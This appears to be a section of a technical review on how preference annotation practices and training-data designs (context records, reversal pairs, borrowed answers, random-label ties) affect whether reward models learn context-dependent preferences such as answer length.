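Pitis and colleagues support annotating context with an upper bound on a reward model's error. Let T(c) be the correct reward gap between two answers in context c, and let M(c) be the gap the reward model gives when its input includes c. If the real context is c but the model guesses k, its error is |T(c) − M(k)|. Adding and subtracting M(c) gives

|T(c) − M(k)| = |T(c) − M(c) + M(c) − M(k)| ≤ |T(c) − M(c)| + |M(c) − M(k)|

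The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it were given the context. The second is how much its gap changes when it infers the wrong context.

Suppose someone writes "Tell me about the fall of the Berlin Wall" but only wants the date. The correct gap, the reward for the long answer minus the reward for "1989", is −2.20. The reward model would give −1.5 if the prompt included what the user wanted, but without that it treats the prompt as a request for a lesson and gives 2.0. Its error is 4.2, of which 0.7 comes from the first term and 3.5 from the second. Training the model on more people who want the date wouldn't reduce this error as long as it still treats this user's prompt as a request for a lesson.

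Usually several contexts are possible. Pitis and colleagues then take the correct gap to be the average of T(z) over all contexts z, weighted by their probabilities p(z). The model averages its own gaps M(z) using its estimates q(z) of those probabilities. Adding and subtracting the average of M(z) under the true probabilities gives

error ≤ Σ p(z) · |T(z) − M(z)| + Σ |M(z)| · |p(z) − q(z)|

If 80% of users want a lesson and the model assumes 60%, the correct gap is 1.32 and the model's gap is 0.60. The error is 0.72, and the bound is 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.00. (Ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't aim for this average. It gives a gap of 1.05 in the running example.)

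At one extreme of the bound, there is no context to guess, and all the error comes from judging the answers by the prompt alone. At the other extreme, the context could be "The preferred response is '1989'." Judging the pair is then trivial, but guessing the context is as hard as working out the best answer.

Useful contexts lie between these extremes. They settle many comparisons, and someone can state or guess them without knowing which answer won. Pitis and colleagues suspect that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than possible answers, so annotators' time might be better spent specifying contexts than ranking answers to ambiguous prompts. The bound can't confirm this hypothesis, because the bound also holds for useless contexts. But it does show that recorded context helps most when the finished product will also supply the context, for example in a system prompt, so that the model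 doesn't have to infer it.

### One pair under different annotation practices

The table shows what an annotator's record might contain for the Berlin Wall prompt. Answer A is the four paragraphs, answer B is "1989", and the annotator has in mind someone who wants the date.

| Practice | What the record might contain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | B is better | None |
| Guidelines that fix a purpose | B is better under the "quick answers" guidelines | Writing the guidelines and training annotators |
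| Separate ratings | Correctness: A 4, B 4. Verbosity: A 4, B 0. B is better | Several extra ratings for each answer |
| Stated scenario | B is better for a user who is checking a quiz answer | Writing scenarios, and judging the pair again for each one |
| Written reason | B is better because "the user only needs the year" | A sentence or two for each choice |
| Several annotators | Four chose A and one chose B | Five times as many judgements |
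| "No difference" and "neither" options | B is better, although the annotator could have chosen "no difference" | Fewer usable choices |
| Stored system prompt and annotator details | B is better, chosen by annotator 17 under "Answer in one line" | Storage and privacy protection |

### Guidelines and separate ratings

Guidelines make annotators more consistent, but they become hidden context unless the developer stores them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators were told to compare answers on instruction following, then on correctness, formatting and clarity, and to choose the shorter answer if two were tied in every other respect. The tie-break is sensible, but the choice doesn't show when an annotator used it, so a reward model could learn to prefer short answers regardless of context.

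*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger successor with extra guidelines for some tasks. For code, annotators also checked for enough comments and an established coding style, and for languages other than English, they marked down answers in the wrong language. A reward model can usually infer from the prompt which of these guidelines applied, but it couldn't if two teams judged similar prompts under different guidelines.

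Annotators may interpret the same guidelines differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" could mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may be consistent, so asking the same person twice won't reveal the problem. More specific questions leave less room for interpretation. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites DeepMind researchers who asked annotators whether answers broke particular rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice.

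Rating each answer on several attributes shows how two answers differ. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing between the two. If the Berlin Wall answers were rated equally correct but not equally verbose, that would rule out a difference in correctness as the reason for the choice and suggest verbosity instead. But the ratings don't show how much verbosity mattered, or whether it would matter for a different request.

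Ratings also miss some preferences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A reward model trained to predict all five ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0 of one trained on helpfulness alone. RewardBench doesn't test whether preferences change with context, so the extra ratings could still help a model predict those changes.

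### Stating the context before the choice

If annotators see a scenario before they choose, the developer knows which context they were supposed to consider. The developer can then show the same pair with a different scenario, as in the reversal dataset described earlier.

People seem to agree well on whether a stated preference fits a described situation. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators gave the same answer for 99.25% of 400 situations. That is far above the 65% agreement that Pitis and colleagues cite for ordinary choices between answers. But deciding whether a preference applies is a different and probably easier task. *PairPref* also revised 112 of the situations before annotation.

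The criterion needs to fit the request. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general criteria written by people predicted preferences between research reports barely better than chance. Criteria that a model generated for each request did much better. Good criteria therefore take a lot of work, because someone has to write them for each request or check the ones a model wrote.

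A stated scenario also limits what the data represent. If developers write scenarios only about quizzes, the data will contain no information about students, however carefully annotators judge each pair.

### Do written reasons match the choices?

A written reason takes less work to write than a scenario and can reveal a context that the developer hadn't thought of. HelpSteer2-Preference includes such reasons, and Wang and colleagues used them to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to explain its comparison of two answers and then name the better one. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for the same model trained to name the better answer without explaining.

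The reasons did help slightly in one category, the difficult chat comparisons, which Wang and colleagues consider closest to their own data. The score there was 82.2 with reasons and 80.0 without. The largest loss was in mathematics and code, where the score fell from 90.9 to 84.9. Free-text reasons from general chat may be poor training for judging code, so reasons may still contain useful information about context.

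People may not know why they chose an answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps.

Some participants then defended the answer they had rejected. One had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, this participant praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Other justifications were vague or still described the answer the participant had originally chosen.

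People can write a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, so a plausible reason is not enough to establish what decided a choice. Their reasons for real choices may still be true. The explanation page showed only one answer, and many of these preferences may have been weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Wu suggests asking annotators to commit to explicit criteria before they choose, which would keep them from inventing reasons afterwards.

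Movva and colleagues found some evidence that annotators' written explanations mention the features on which two answers differ. They represented each pair of answers by the difference between the answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that capture the meaning of a text. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference using about four features from a list of 32, and had a language model name the features. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% mentioned at least one of the features on which the two answers differed, while 33.3% mentioned at least one of four random features that did not apply to the pair.

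However, this only shows that annotators often mention real differences between the answers. The participant who praised the wrong Lucifer answer also described something that was in it. A better test would change the feature the annotator gave as a reason and see whether their choice changes.

Developers can make reasons even easier to collect by letting annotators choose from a list. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators marked their chosen answer as more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or better for another reason. The link between the reasons they picked and how often they agreed was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). For the Berlin Wall pair, "more concise" would record that length mattered, but not that the user was checking a quiz answer.

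### Keeping disagreement

When annotators disagree about an ambiguous prompt, some may be imagining different users. Developers often discard these cases. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements and removed the 10% of pairs where even these differed by more than two points. They then removed another 22% because their average judgement rounded to zero.

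These steps raised weighted Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, from 0.489 to 0.878. The remaining labels are probably less noisy, but the filter can't distinguish carelessness from a preference that depends on context. If four annotators picture a student and one pictures someone checking a date, the filter may remove the fifth judgement as an outlier.

Keeping every vote would preserve disagreement but not explain it. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that some disagreement is noise. When they removed annotators who gave inconsistent answers, the majority vote on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They recommend repeating questions in later sessions, rewording them and changing the order of the answers to see which preferences are stable.

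An annotator might choose differently between the same two responses because they imagined a student asking the first time and a quiz player the second. The choices would look inconsistent even if both were sensible. Developers could check for this by repeating the comparison with the context stated. If the choices become consistent, the missing context probably caused the disagreement; otherwise, noise is more likely.

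Response times are also easy to store. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats faster choices as a sign of stronger preferences, but compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's choices, because some people are faster than others. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% of the data. Real times would be harder to interpret for the running example, because reading four paragraphs takes longer than reading "1989", whichever answer the annotator prefers.

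### Ties and unusable pairs

Without a "no difference" option, annotators have to express a preference even where they have none. Wang and colleagues left this option out to make annotators look harder for small differences. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a tie option and another for pairs that are impossible to judge or in which both answers are bad. It also shows annotators a short criterion next to the answers.

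Too many ties may hide real differences. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, some annotators never declared a tie, while others did so for up to 25.7% of pairs. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. They may have missed real differences, or they may have been more honest about their uncertainty, so the correlation alone is a weak argument for forcing annotators to choose.

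A "neither" option lets annotators record that no reply is acceptable. In *PairPref*, both annotators found no acceptable reply in 20 of the 400 situations, and at least one found none in 46. A forced choice in those situations would reveal little about what people want. If both Berlin Wall answers gave the wrong year, the preference for the shorter one would probably be equally uninformative.

### Who made the choice?

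An annotator's identity can stand in for tastes that nobody has written down. Movva and colleagues tested this on Community Alignment, a dataset with annotator IDs. Annotators differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

Learning a separate weight for this one feature from up to 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions of their other choices by at most 1.1% on a measure of ranking accuracy. An ID also doesn't help with a new user, and one person's preferences may change from task to task. The developer needs to describe users in terms that also apply to people outside the dataset.

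Pitis and colleagues tried to infer such descriptions from past choices. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile of each of the five invented users from their earlier test, based on a few of that user's choices. Their fine-tuned reward model then used each profile to predict that user's choices on other prompts.

| Information about the user | Average agreement with the user's choices (%) |
|---|---|
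| None | 52.8 |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7 |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6 |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2 |
| True profile | 80.3 |

The profile inferred from 32 choices gave about 85% of the improvement that the true profile gave. Almost three quarters of this gain came from the two users whose tastes differed most from the reward model's defaults. For one of them, who liked creative and narrative answers, agreement rose from 31% to 76%. For the user whose tastes were hardest to predict, it rose only from 53% to 61%.

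Real users would probably be harder to describe. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the true profiles too, using the same instructions, and chose the answers. Each invented user's tastes therefore fit in one paragraph written by GPT-4 Turbo, but real people's tastes may not.

### When the context gives away the answer

Developers already have many comparisons with no recorded context, and a language model could try to fill it in. When Pitis and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena, UltraRM gained much more from criteria that GPT-4 wrote after seeing the human choice than from criteria it wrote without seeing it. The difference was even larger for their fine-tuned reward model, which agreed with 77.2% of the human choices with no criterion, 78.1% with criteria written without seeing the choice, and 90.9% with criteria written after seeing it.

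The higher figure may partly reflect label leakage, which occurs when a model's input contains information about the answer it is supposed to predict. One bit is enough to identify which of two answers won. Suppose GPT-4 writes "gives thorough background" whenever the long answer won and "gets straight to the point" whenever the short one won. A reward model that follows these criteria would always pick the winner, even if the voters cared about accuracy and never noticed the length.

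The instructions to GPT-4 ruled out vague criteria such as "level of detail" and criteria that answered the prompt, but they allowed criteria that described a distinctive feature of the winning answer. Such a criterion is close to the extreme case of the bound, where the context identifies the winner. Someone still has to guess the criterion for a new pair, and judging by the 78.1%, GPT-4 apparently couldn't do this well without seeing the verdict.

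Some of the criteria may still be correct, so 90.9% could be a reasonable upper limit on what good annotation would achieve for these pairs. Asking the voters to confirm the criteria might not show whether they are correct, since Wu's participants accepted choices they had never made. Inferring the criterion from some of a person's choices and testing it on others would be more convincing. The profile experiment did this, so its results can't come from leaked labels for the test pairs.

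Later work on rubrics has a similar problem. In *C2* (2026), two models judged pairs of answers using rubrics they wrote themselves. Random rubrics changed their accuracy by less than 2.5 points, but rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly raised it by 8.2 points for one model and 13.6 for the other. GPT-5 based its ratings partly on how well each rubric separated the chosen answer from the rejected one, so it could have picked rubrics that happened to favour the right answer.

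*OpenRubrics* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026) also use language models to write rubrics from the chosen and rejected answers, and they keep a rubric only if a model that follows it reproduces the recorded choice. But "gets straight to the point" and "contains no errors" might both pass this filter, so it doesn't identify the real reason for the choice.

Leakage is less of a risk when one short text has to explain many choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* looks for a list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct the labels of a whole dataset. Such a list is too short to name the winner of each pair, but it may also miss the exceptions that make a preference depend on context.

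Information from outside the comparison can also help. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that rubrics were more accurate when the model that wrote them was given a reference answer. A reference answer for the Berlin Wall prompt would show what a good reply contains, but not which of the two answers the annotator chose.

### Mixing datasets without recording their source

Combining several preference datasets can hide context that was obvious when they were separate. Movva and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of answers from each of several datasets and had a language model compare the answers in each pair on the same features. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

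Some preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while annotators for PRISM, a dataset with many conversations about contentious topics, strongly disliked it. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance, but annotators for Community Alignment did not.

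Suppose jokes win 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 40% in another of the same size. A Bradley-Terry model would learn a weight of 0.41 for jokes if trained only on the first dataset, and −0.41 if trained only on the second. If it trained on both and couldn't tell them apart, it would learn a weight of zero. Recording the source, for example with a separate system prompt for each dataset, would let the model learn both preferences. The developer would then have to decide which one the finished assistant should follow.

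The prompts may already reveal the source, as they often do for the two kinds of labels in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of different prompts from that of different annotators. A source label adds little if the prompts explain the reversal, but the model needs the label or something similar if the annotators do.

Labelling the source also can't fix a preference that is too broad within one dataset. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators opposed sustainability, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In the examples, the topic seems irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model trained on these choices might also give such answers lower scores when someone asks how to reduce a building's emissions.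 To prevent that, the data would need prompts for which sustainability is part of a good answer.

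## How can training data be built so that context counts?

Preference reversal pairs are the most direct way to teach a reward model when a preference applies, but someone has to think of the contexts first. Other designs train the model to distinguish answers that fit their prompt from those that don't, or to rely less on a feature such as length. These designs require less knowledge of context, but they can also weaken preferences that are right for some prompts.

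The table gives an example of each design. "The history" is the four-paragraph answer about the Berlin Wall.

| Design | Example | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reversal pair | The history beats "1989" for "Teach me about the fall of the Berlin Wall". "1989" beats the history for "What year did the Berlin Wall fall?" | Which prompts call for a long answer |
| System prompt for each data source | A joke beats a sober answer under "Forum votes". The sober answer wins under "Safety annotation" | Which preferences go with which source |
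| Extra weight on exceptions | The developer trains more on pairs in which the shorter answer won | To rely less on length |
| Borrowed answer | "1989" beats the tyre instructions for "What year did the Berlin Wall fall?" | Whether an answer fits its prompt |
| Prompt reconstruction | A pair counts for more if the chosen answer makes the prompt easier to guess | To favour answers closely tied to their prompt |
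| Tie pair | Two equally good histories, one wordier than the other, with a random label | To ignore length |

### Teaching the reversal directly

A reversal pair shows the model the same two answers twice, with opposite labels. Suppose the model scores the history g points above "1989" whatever the prompt. Its average loss on the two records is

½ [−log σ(g) − log σ(−g)]

This is lowest at g = 0, which is no better than guessing. The model can only do better by using the prompt.

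Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Mistral RM, on their reversal dataset together with general preference data. The general data matter because each answer in a reversal pair is preferred in one context and rejected in the other, so the model can't learn from these pairs what makes an answer good in both.

Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy when the criteria were stated from 87% to 98.5%. This means it got at least 97% of pairs right in both contexts, up from at least 73%. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and the test items, so the model may have partly learned how GPT-4 Turbo matches answers to criteria.

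Multifaceted Bench is a more informative test because its contexts are system prompts from another dataset. Accuracy on it rose from 68% to 79%, so the model had evidently learned something about using context that carried over to contexts unlike those in its training data. This is encouraging because developers can't list every context in advance, although the model still chose wrongly in about a fifth of cases.

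### A system prompt for each data source

Developers already know which dataset each comparison came from, and they can also use that as context. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early example, in which one reward model received different system prompts for different kinds of preference data, so it could apply one set of preferences to code and another to conversation.

Using each pair's dataset as its context doesn't require anyone to judge the pairs again, but the dataset is only a coarse description of context. On average, annotators may favor jokes in one dataset and disfavor them in another, even though annotators in both like jokes in a birthday message and dislike them in medical advice.

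The model may also fail to learn what the system prompt means if each dataset has its own kind of request, because it can then learn each preference from the request alone. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, a reward model received the objective behind each label and still failed on new combinations of objective and prompt type. To avoid this, the data has to include reversal pairs, which are records that repeat a request under different system prompts, with different labels where the preferences differ.

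### When reversed pairs did harm

Mao and colleagues also trained on reversed pairs, and the reward model got worse. They started from SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit replies. For a random half of the pairs, they added a copy with the labels swapped and a sentence added to the end of the prompt. If the originally chosen reply was longer, the sentence asked for a response "as short as possible". Otherwise, it asked for one as long as possible.

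They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| With reversed pairs, ordinary training | 46.4 | 36.5 |
| With reversed pairs, priority to pairs with a small prompt-free gap | 51.6 | 46.7 |

Under ordinary training, the part of the reward that does not depend on the prompt came to give higher scores to the replies that people had originally rejected. Mao and colleagues attribute this to how easy the reversed pairs are. Their prompts ask for the shortest answer, so length alone determines the label, while the original pairs require a judgement of quality. The model learned the easy pairs quickly and applied the same preferences to the original prompts.

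The two kinds of reversed pair differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. Pitis and colleagues' dataset gives each item its own criteria, so a model has to read them. Mao and colleagues used only two sentences, and a small model may have handled them badly. Pitis and colleagues also started from a trained reward model that already chose correctly 87% of the time when given a criterion.

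The quality of the rejected answers probably matters too. Both answers in Pitis and colleagues' items are reasonable, while a Reddit reply may have lost because it was wrong. In that case, swapping the labels teaches the model to prefer a wrong reply to a correct one if the wrong one is shorter, which few people who ask for a short answer would want. This could explain the new preference for rejected replies even if length plays no special role.

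Pitis and colleagues also tested whether the model followed the added context, while Mao and colleagues used RewardBench, which mostly tests general quality. Mao and colleagues' model may therefore have become better at following requests for short answers even as its RewardBench score fell. Because Pitis and colleagues' dataset leaves out reversals about length, neither experiment shows that reversal pairs can teach a model when to prefer a longer answer. A useful next experiment would be to train a model on two correct answers of different lengths, with many prompts that favour one or the other, and then test it on new prompts of both kinds.

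### Training more on the exceptions

The priority rule that repaired the damage also works on ordinary data. In each batch, the method estimates the prompt-free part of the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers. It then uses a threshold, updated during training, to separate pairs where this part is small from pairs where it is large. The model trains on the first group, and the other pairs return to the pool, where they can be considered again a limited number of times.

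A negative prompt-free gap means that the model's general preferences favour the rejected answer. If the model has started to reward length, the pairs with a negative gap are mostly those in which the shorter answer won. Training on them either weakens the preference for length or teaches the model what was special about the prompt, and Mao and colleagues consider both useful. Training on a pair with a large positive gap could lower the loss just by strengthening a preference the model already applies everywhere.

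To test the rule, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, selected SHP pairs so that the chosen reply was longer 80% of the time. Prioritizing pairs with small gaps raised the one-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%. Most of the gain came from ordinary chat (78.0% to 86.8%) and safety (36.4% to 45.1%). On difficult chat comparisons, the model stayed at about 30%, far below chance. The 80% imbalance is also stronger than in most real data. According to earlier work cited in the paper, the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets.

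The rule also helped on a more typical mixture of 300,000 pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72% to 82% for an eight-billion-parameter model and from 66% to 75% for a seven-billion-parameter one. But models don't rank the same two answers under different prompts in RewardBench, so the gain may come from weaker general biases rather than better use of context.

Wang and colleagues find the exceptions with a more elaborate method. They take many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and check whether copies that do better on a given training pair also do better on parts of a benchmark. They use these relationships to compute how much weight each training pair should get to change the benchmark results in the desired way, and then retrain the model with those weights.

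The weights were chosen to reduce reliance on style. They were expected to lower performance on the RM-Bench pairs where the right answer is more elaborate (Easy) and raise it where the right answer is plainer (Hard). For a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed.

The average hides a serious drop in accuracy, from 96.3% to 52.2%, on Easy pairs for safety prompts that deserve an answer. In these pairs, a full answer should beat a refusal, and the full answer is usually much longer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. These pairs provide evidence that needless refusals are bad, but the new weights had reduced their influence. The computed weight was negative for about 5% of all training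 pairs, and the method swapped their labels.

They then set a separate target for each of five subject areas. Accuracy on Hard still rose by 10.2 points, accuracy on Easy fell by only 5.6, and overall accuracy rose by 1.7. But on the separate benchmark RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 under the single target. Subject areas are a rough kind of context, and these results give only mixed support to the idea that more specific targets avoid the damage. Within each area, the method is still meant to reduce reliance on style for every prompt.

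### Answers borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* (2024), short for robust reward model, adds answers from other prompts to the training data. It labels an answer written for the prompt as better than one taken from another prompt, even if annotators rejected the first answer in its original comparison. It labels two answers taken from other prompts as equally good. For the question about the Berlin Wall, the reward model should learn to score both "1989" and the history above the tyre instructions, and to give the twelve-step and two-sentence instructions the same score.

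Unlike ordinary preference data, these pairs penalize a reward model that ignores the prompt. A model that gives any well-organized list a high score will rank the twelve steps above "1989" and get the comparison wrong.

But the added pairs don't show which of two fitting answers to prefer. "1989" and the history both beat the tyre instructions, but those comparisons don't rank the two against each other. The tie between borrowed answers teaches the model to ignore length only when neither answer fits the prompt. A model could agree with all the added pairs and still follow the rule "among answers that fit the prompt, longer is better". It would then score the history above "1989" when the user only needs the year.

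Borrowed answers could teach a wrong preference about refusals. Suppose someone asks for malware, and the rejected answer provides it. A refusal borrowed from another request would be a better reply, but RRM's labelling marks the malware as preferred because it was written for the prompt.

The evidence on whether this happens is inconsistent. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a reproduction of RRM with a nine-billion-parameter model in which reasoning accuracy rose from 82.9% to 91.4%, but safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.0%. In Mao and colleagues' reproduction with an eight-billion-parameter model, safety accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two teams used different base models and training samples, and Lu and colleagues also had to adapt how RRM handles ties.

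### Guessing the prompt from the answer

Lu and colleagues' own method also concerns how well an answer fits its prompt, but it doesn't need answers borrowed from other prompts. They trained a simple decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the answer, using 20,000 prompts with four answers each. Each prompt's answers differ in style, so the decoder should learn to use what they have in common.

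The squared prediction error s is small when the answer reveals what the prompt asked. Lu and colleagues add the error to the ordinary loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k(s⁺ − s⁻))

Here k sets the strength of the adjustment. If the chosen answer reveals the prompt better than the rejected one, s⁺ − s⁻ is negative, so the loss is larger and the pair has more influence on training. If the rejected answer reveals the prompt better, the pair has less influence.

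In a test with 300 answers, another model rewrote each answer to make it longer or more flattering. The decoder assigned a smaller error to the original than to the rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it assigned a smaller error to the chosen answer than to the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues see this as a strength because the signal adds information that the human labels lack. It also means that the decoder detects padding and flattery but can't tell which of two relevant answers people prefer.

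The adjustment raised the nine-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. It also nearly removed the model's overall length preference. Given a long and a short version of the same answer, the ordinary model favoured one length about three quarters of the time, while the adjusted model split 48% to 52%. This is a good result on a test of bias, but as with the earlier length corrections, an overall average can't show whether the model favours each version in the contexts where that version is appropriate.

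The signal would also wrongly give less influence to a comparison in which "1989" was the better answer. Nobody could guess the question from "1989", whereas the history makes the topic obvious. This may only matter for very short replies, since Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the decoder's error and answer length in a sample of answers.

Refusals raise the same difficulty. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a good refusal may reveal less about a harmful request than an answer that complies. They switch the adjustment off for the roughly 7% of pairs where the chosen answer's error is much larger. Safety accuracy still fell slightly, from 89.7% to 88.2%, and from 83.2% to 79.1% for a two-billion-parameter model.

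### Ties with random labels

Tie training directly teaches a reward model to be indifferent to surface features. Moya and colleagues add pairs of equally good answers that differ in some surface feature, label the winner at random, and leave the training loss unchanged. Their theorem on spurious features explains why more ordinary data won't help.

For a tie, the model's average loss over the two possible labels is lowest when it scores both answers equally, by the same formula as for a reversal pair. But both labels in a tie come with the same context, so the model can't lower its loss by using the prompt, only by bringing the two scores closer together.

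For a log-linear policy with small reward gaps, and under some simplifying conditions, Moya and colleagues prove that

new spurious weight / old spurious weight ≤ αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data. The average squared difference in the spurious feature is λ within ordinary pairs and σ² within ties. If 30% of the pairs are ties and their answers differ in length as much as those in ordinary pairs, the ratio is at most 0.70. If they differ twice as much, σ² is 4λ and the bound is 0.37. Ties are therefore more useful when their answers differ more in the spurious feature.

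The table shows the percentage of times the model in the earlier hotel experiment chose the better hotel, when none of the training pairs were ties and when 30% were.

| Training data | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| Ties with little contrast | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| Ties with a large contrast | 92 | 83 | 87 |

Large-contrast ties raised accuracy by 23 points under the reversed correlation without lowering it on data like the training set. In a separate series of runs, 10% ties produced about half of the largest gain. However, the model did slightly better when better hotels had smaller lobbies than when lobby size was unrelated to quality, which doesn't fit the theory. If ties only shrank the model's preference for large lobbies, it should have done worse.

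In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues ask which ties to use when a developer can afford only a few. A tie that the model already scores equally has no effect on training. They prove that, under a simple statistical model of the ties, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

m · tanh(m / 2)

where m is the gap that a model trained without ties assigns to the pair. The best choice is then to take the ties with the largest gaps, whichever answer is ahead. If the model adds 1.05 points for each unit of length, a tie with a difference of three units is expected to help nearly six times as much as a tie with a difference of one.

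With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on hotels was 92.1% when the correlations were reversed, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In another task, the safe answer was always the better one, but it usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy on that task was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties.

The method assumes that the developer already has reliable ties. In these experiments, a program made them by replacing irrelevant hotel details or deleting emojis. With real answers, a large score gap may instead mean that the answers aren't equally good. If someone mistakenly labels a thorough tutorial and a sketchy one as a tie, a good reward model will give them very different scores, and the selection rule will rank that pair near the top.

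### Indifference or conditions?

Tie training is safest for features that should never matter, such as the size of a hotel lobby in the synthetic task, but length sometimes should matter. The next table applies three of the designs to the running example of 80% tutorials and 20% quick facts.

The ties make up 30% of the data and occur equally often with both kinds of prompt. Their answers differ in length as much as those in the other pairs, so the ties are false here, because the annotators do care about length. Weighting the exceptions more heavily makes the longer and the shorter answer win equally often overall. In the reversal data, every pair of answers appears under both kinds of prompt. The last column shows how much a model can reduce its average training loss by learning to treat the two kinds of prompt differently.

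| Training data | Length weight if the model uses the prompt: tutorials | Quick facts | Length weight if it doesn't | Loss saved by using the prompt (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.20 | −2.20 | 1.05 | 0.248 |
| With ties | 1.27 | −1.27 | 0.70 | 0.109 |
| Extra weight on exceptions | 1.15 | −3.24 | 0 | 0.282 |
| Reversal pairs | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0 | 0.368 |

The ties pull every length preference towards zero, whether right or wrong. A model that ignores the prompt still scores the history above "1989" when the prompt asks for a quick fact, but by a smaller margin. The ties also cut the benefit of learning the conditional rule by more than half, which makes it more likely that early stopping or a penalty on large weights will prevent the model from learning it.

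Giving exceptions extra weight removes the context-free preference, while training still rewards learning the conditional one. But a model that uses the prompt then underestimates how much people like long tutorials and overestimates how much they like short factual answers. A model that can't distinguish the prompts well becomes indifferent to length and loses a preference that was right for 80% of requests. The earlier results on general length corrections show the same kind of loss on real data.

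Reversal pairs keep the correct weights and offer the largest benefit for using the prompt. Having equal numbers of both prompts also cancels the general push towards length that misleads early training on the original data, so even a weak signal about the type of prompt moves both preferences in the right direction from the start.

However, the developer had to know that tutorials and quick facts call for different lengths. If nobody thought of letters of condolence, the reversal pairs contain no evidence about how long such a letter should be. The gain on Multifaceted Bench suggests that training on many contexts helps with new ones, but this training doesn't guarantee the right preference in any particular case.

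If annotators mark two answers as tied only where length makes no difference to their judgment, a reward model could in principle learn to ignore length on those prompts and nowhere else, since each pair is stored with its prompt. This requires the model to distinguish prompts well, because ties affect other prompts through shared features, just as ordinary preferences do. A reward model that has trouble separating tutorials from quick facts will also have trouble separating out the prompts on which length doesn't matter.

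Developers can choose between the designs separately for each feature. They could show annotators answers that differ only in that feature, under several kinds of prompt, and count which version wins. If the preference reverses between prompts, the feature needs reversal pairs, and the annotators' judgements already provide some. If the choices are close to even under every kind of prompt, ties are appropriate. If the same version wins under every kind, a context-free rule may be fine.

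With 100 judgements for each kind of prompt, a 60% win rate is about two standard errors from an even split. Collecting that many is feasible for length, lists, hedging and a few other known features, but not for every feature a reward model might pick up. For features nobody has thought of, tied pairs that differ in many ways at once are probably still the best option, even though some of them will weaken a preference that was right in some contexts.
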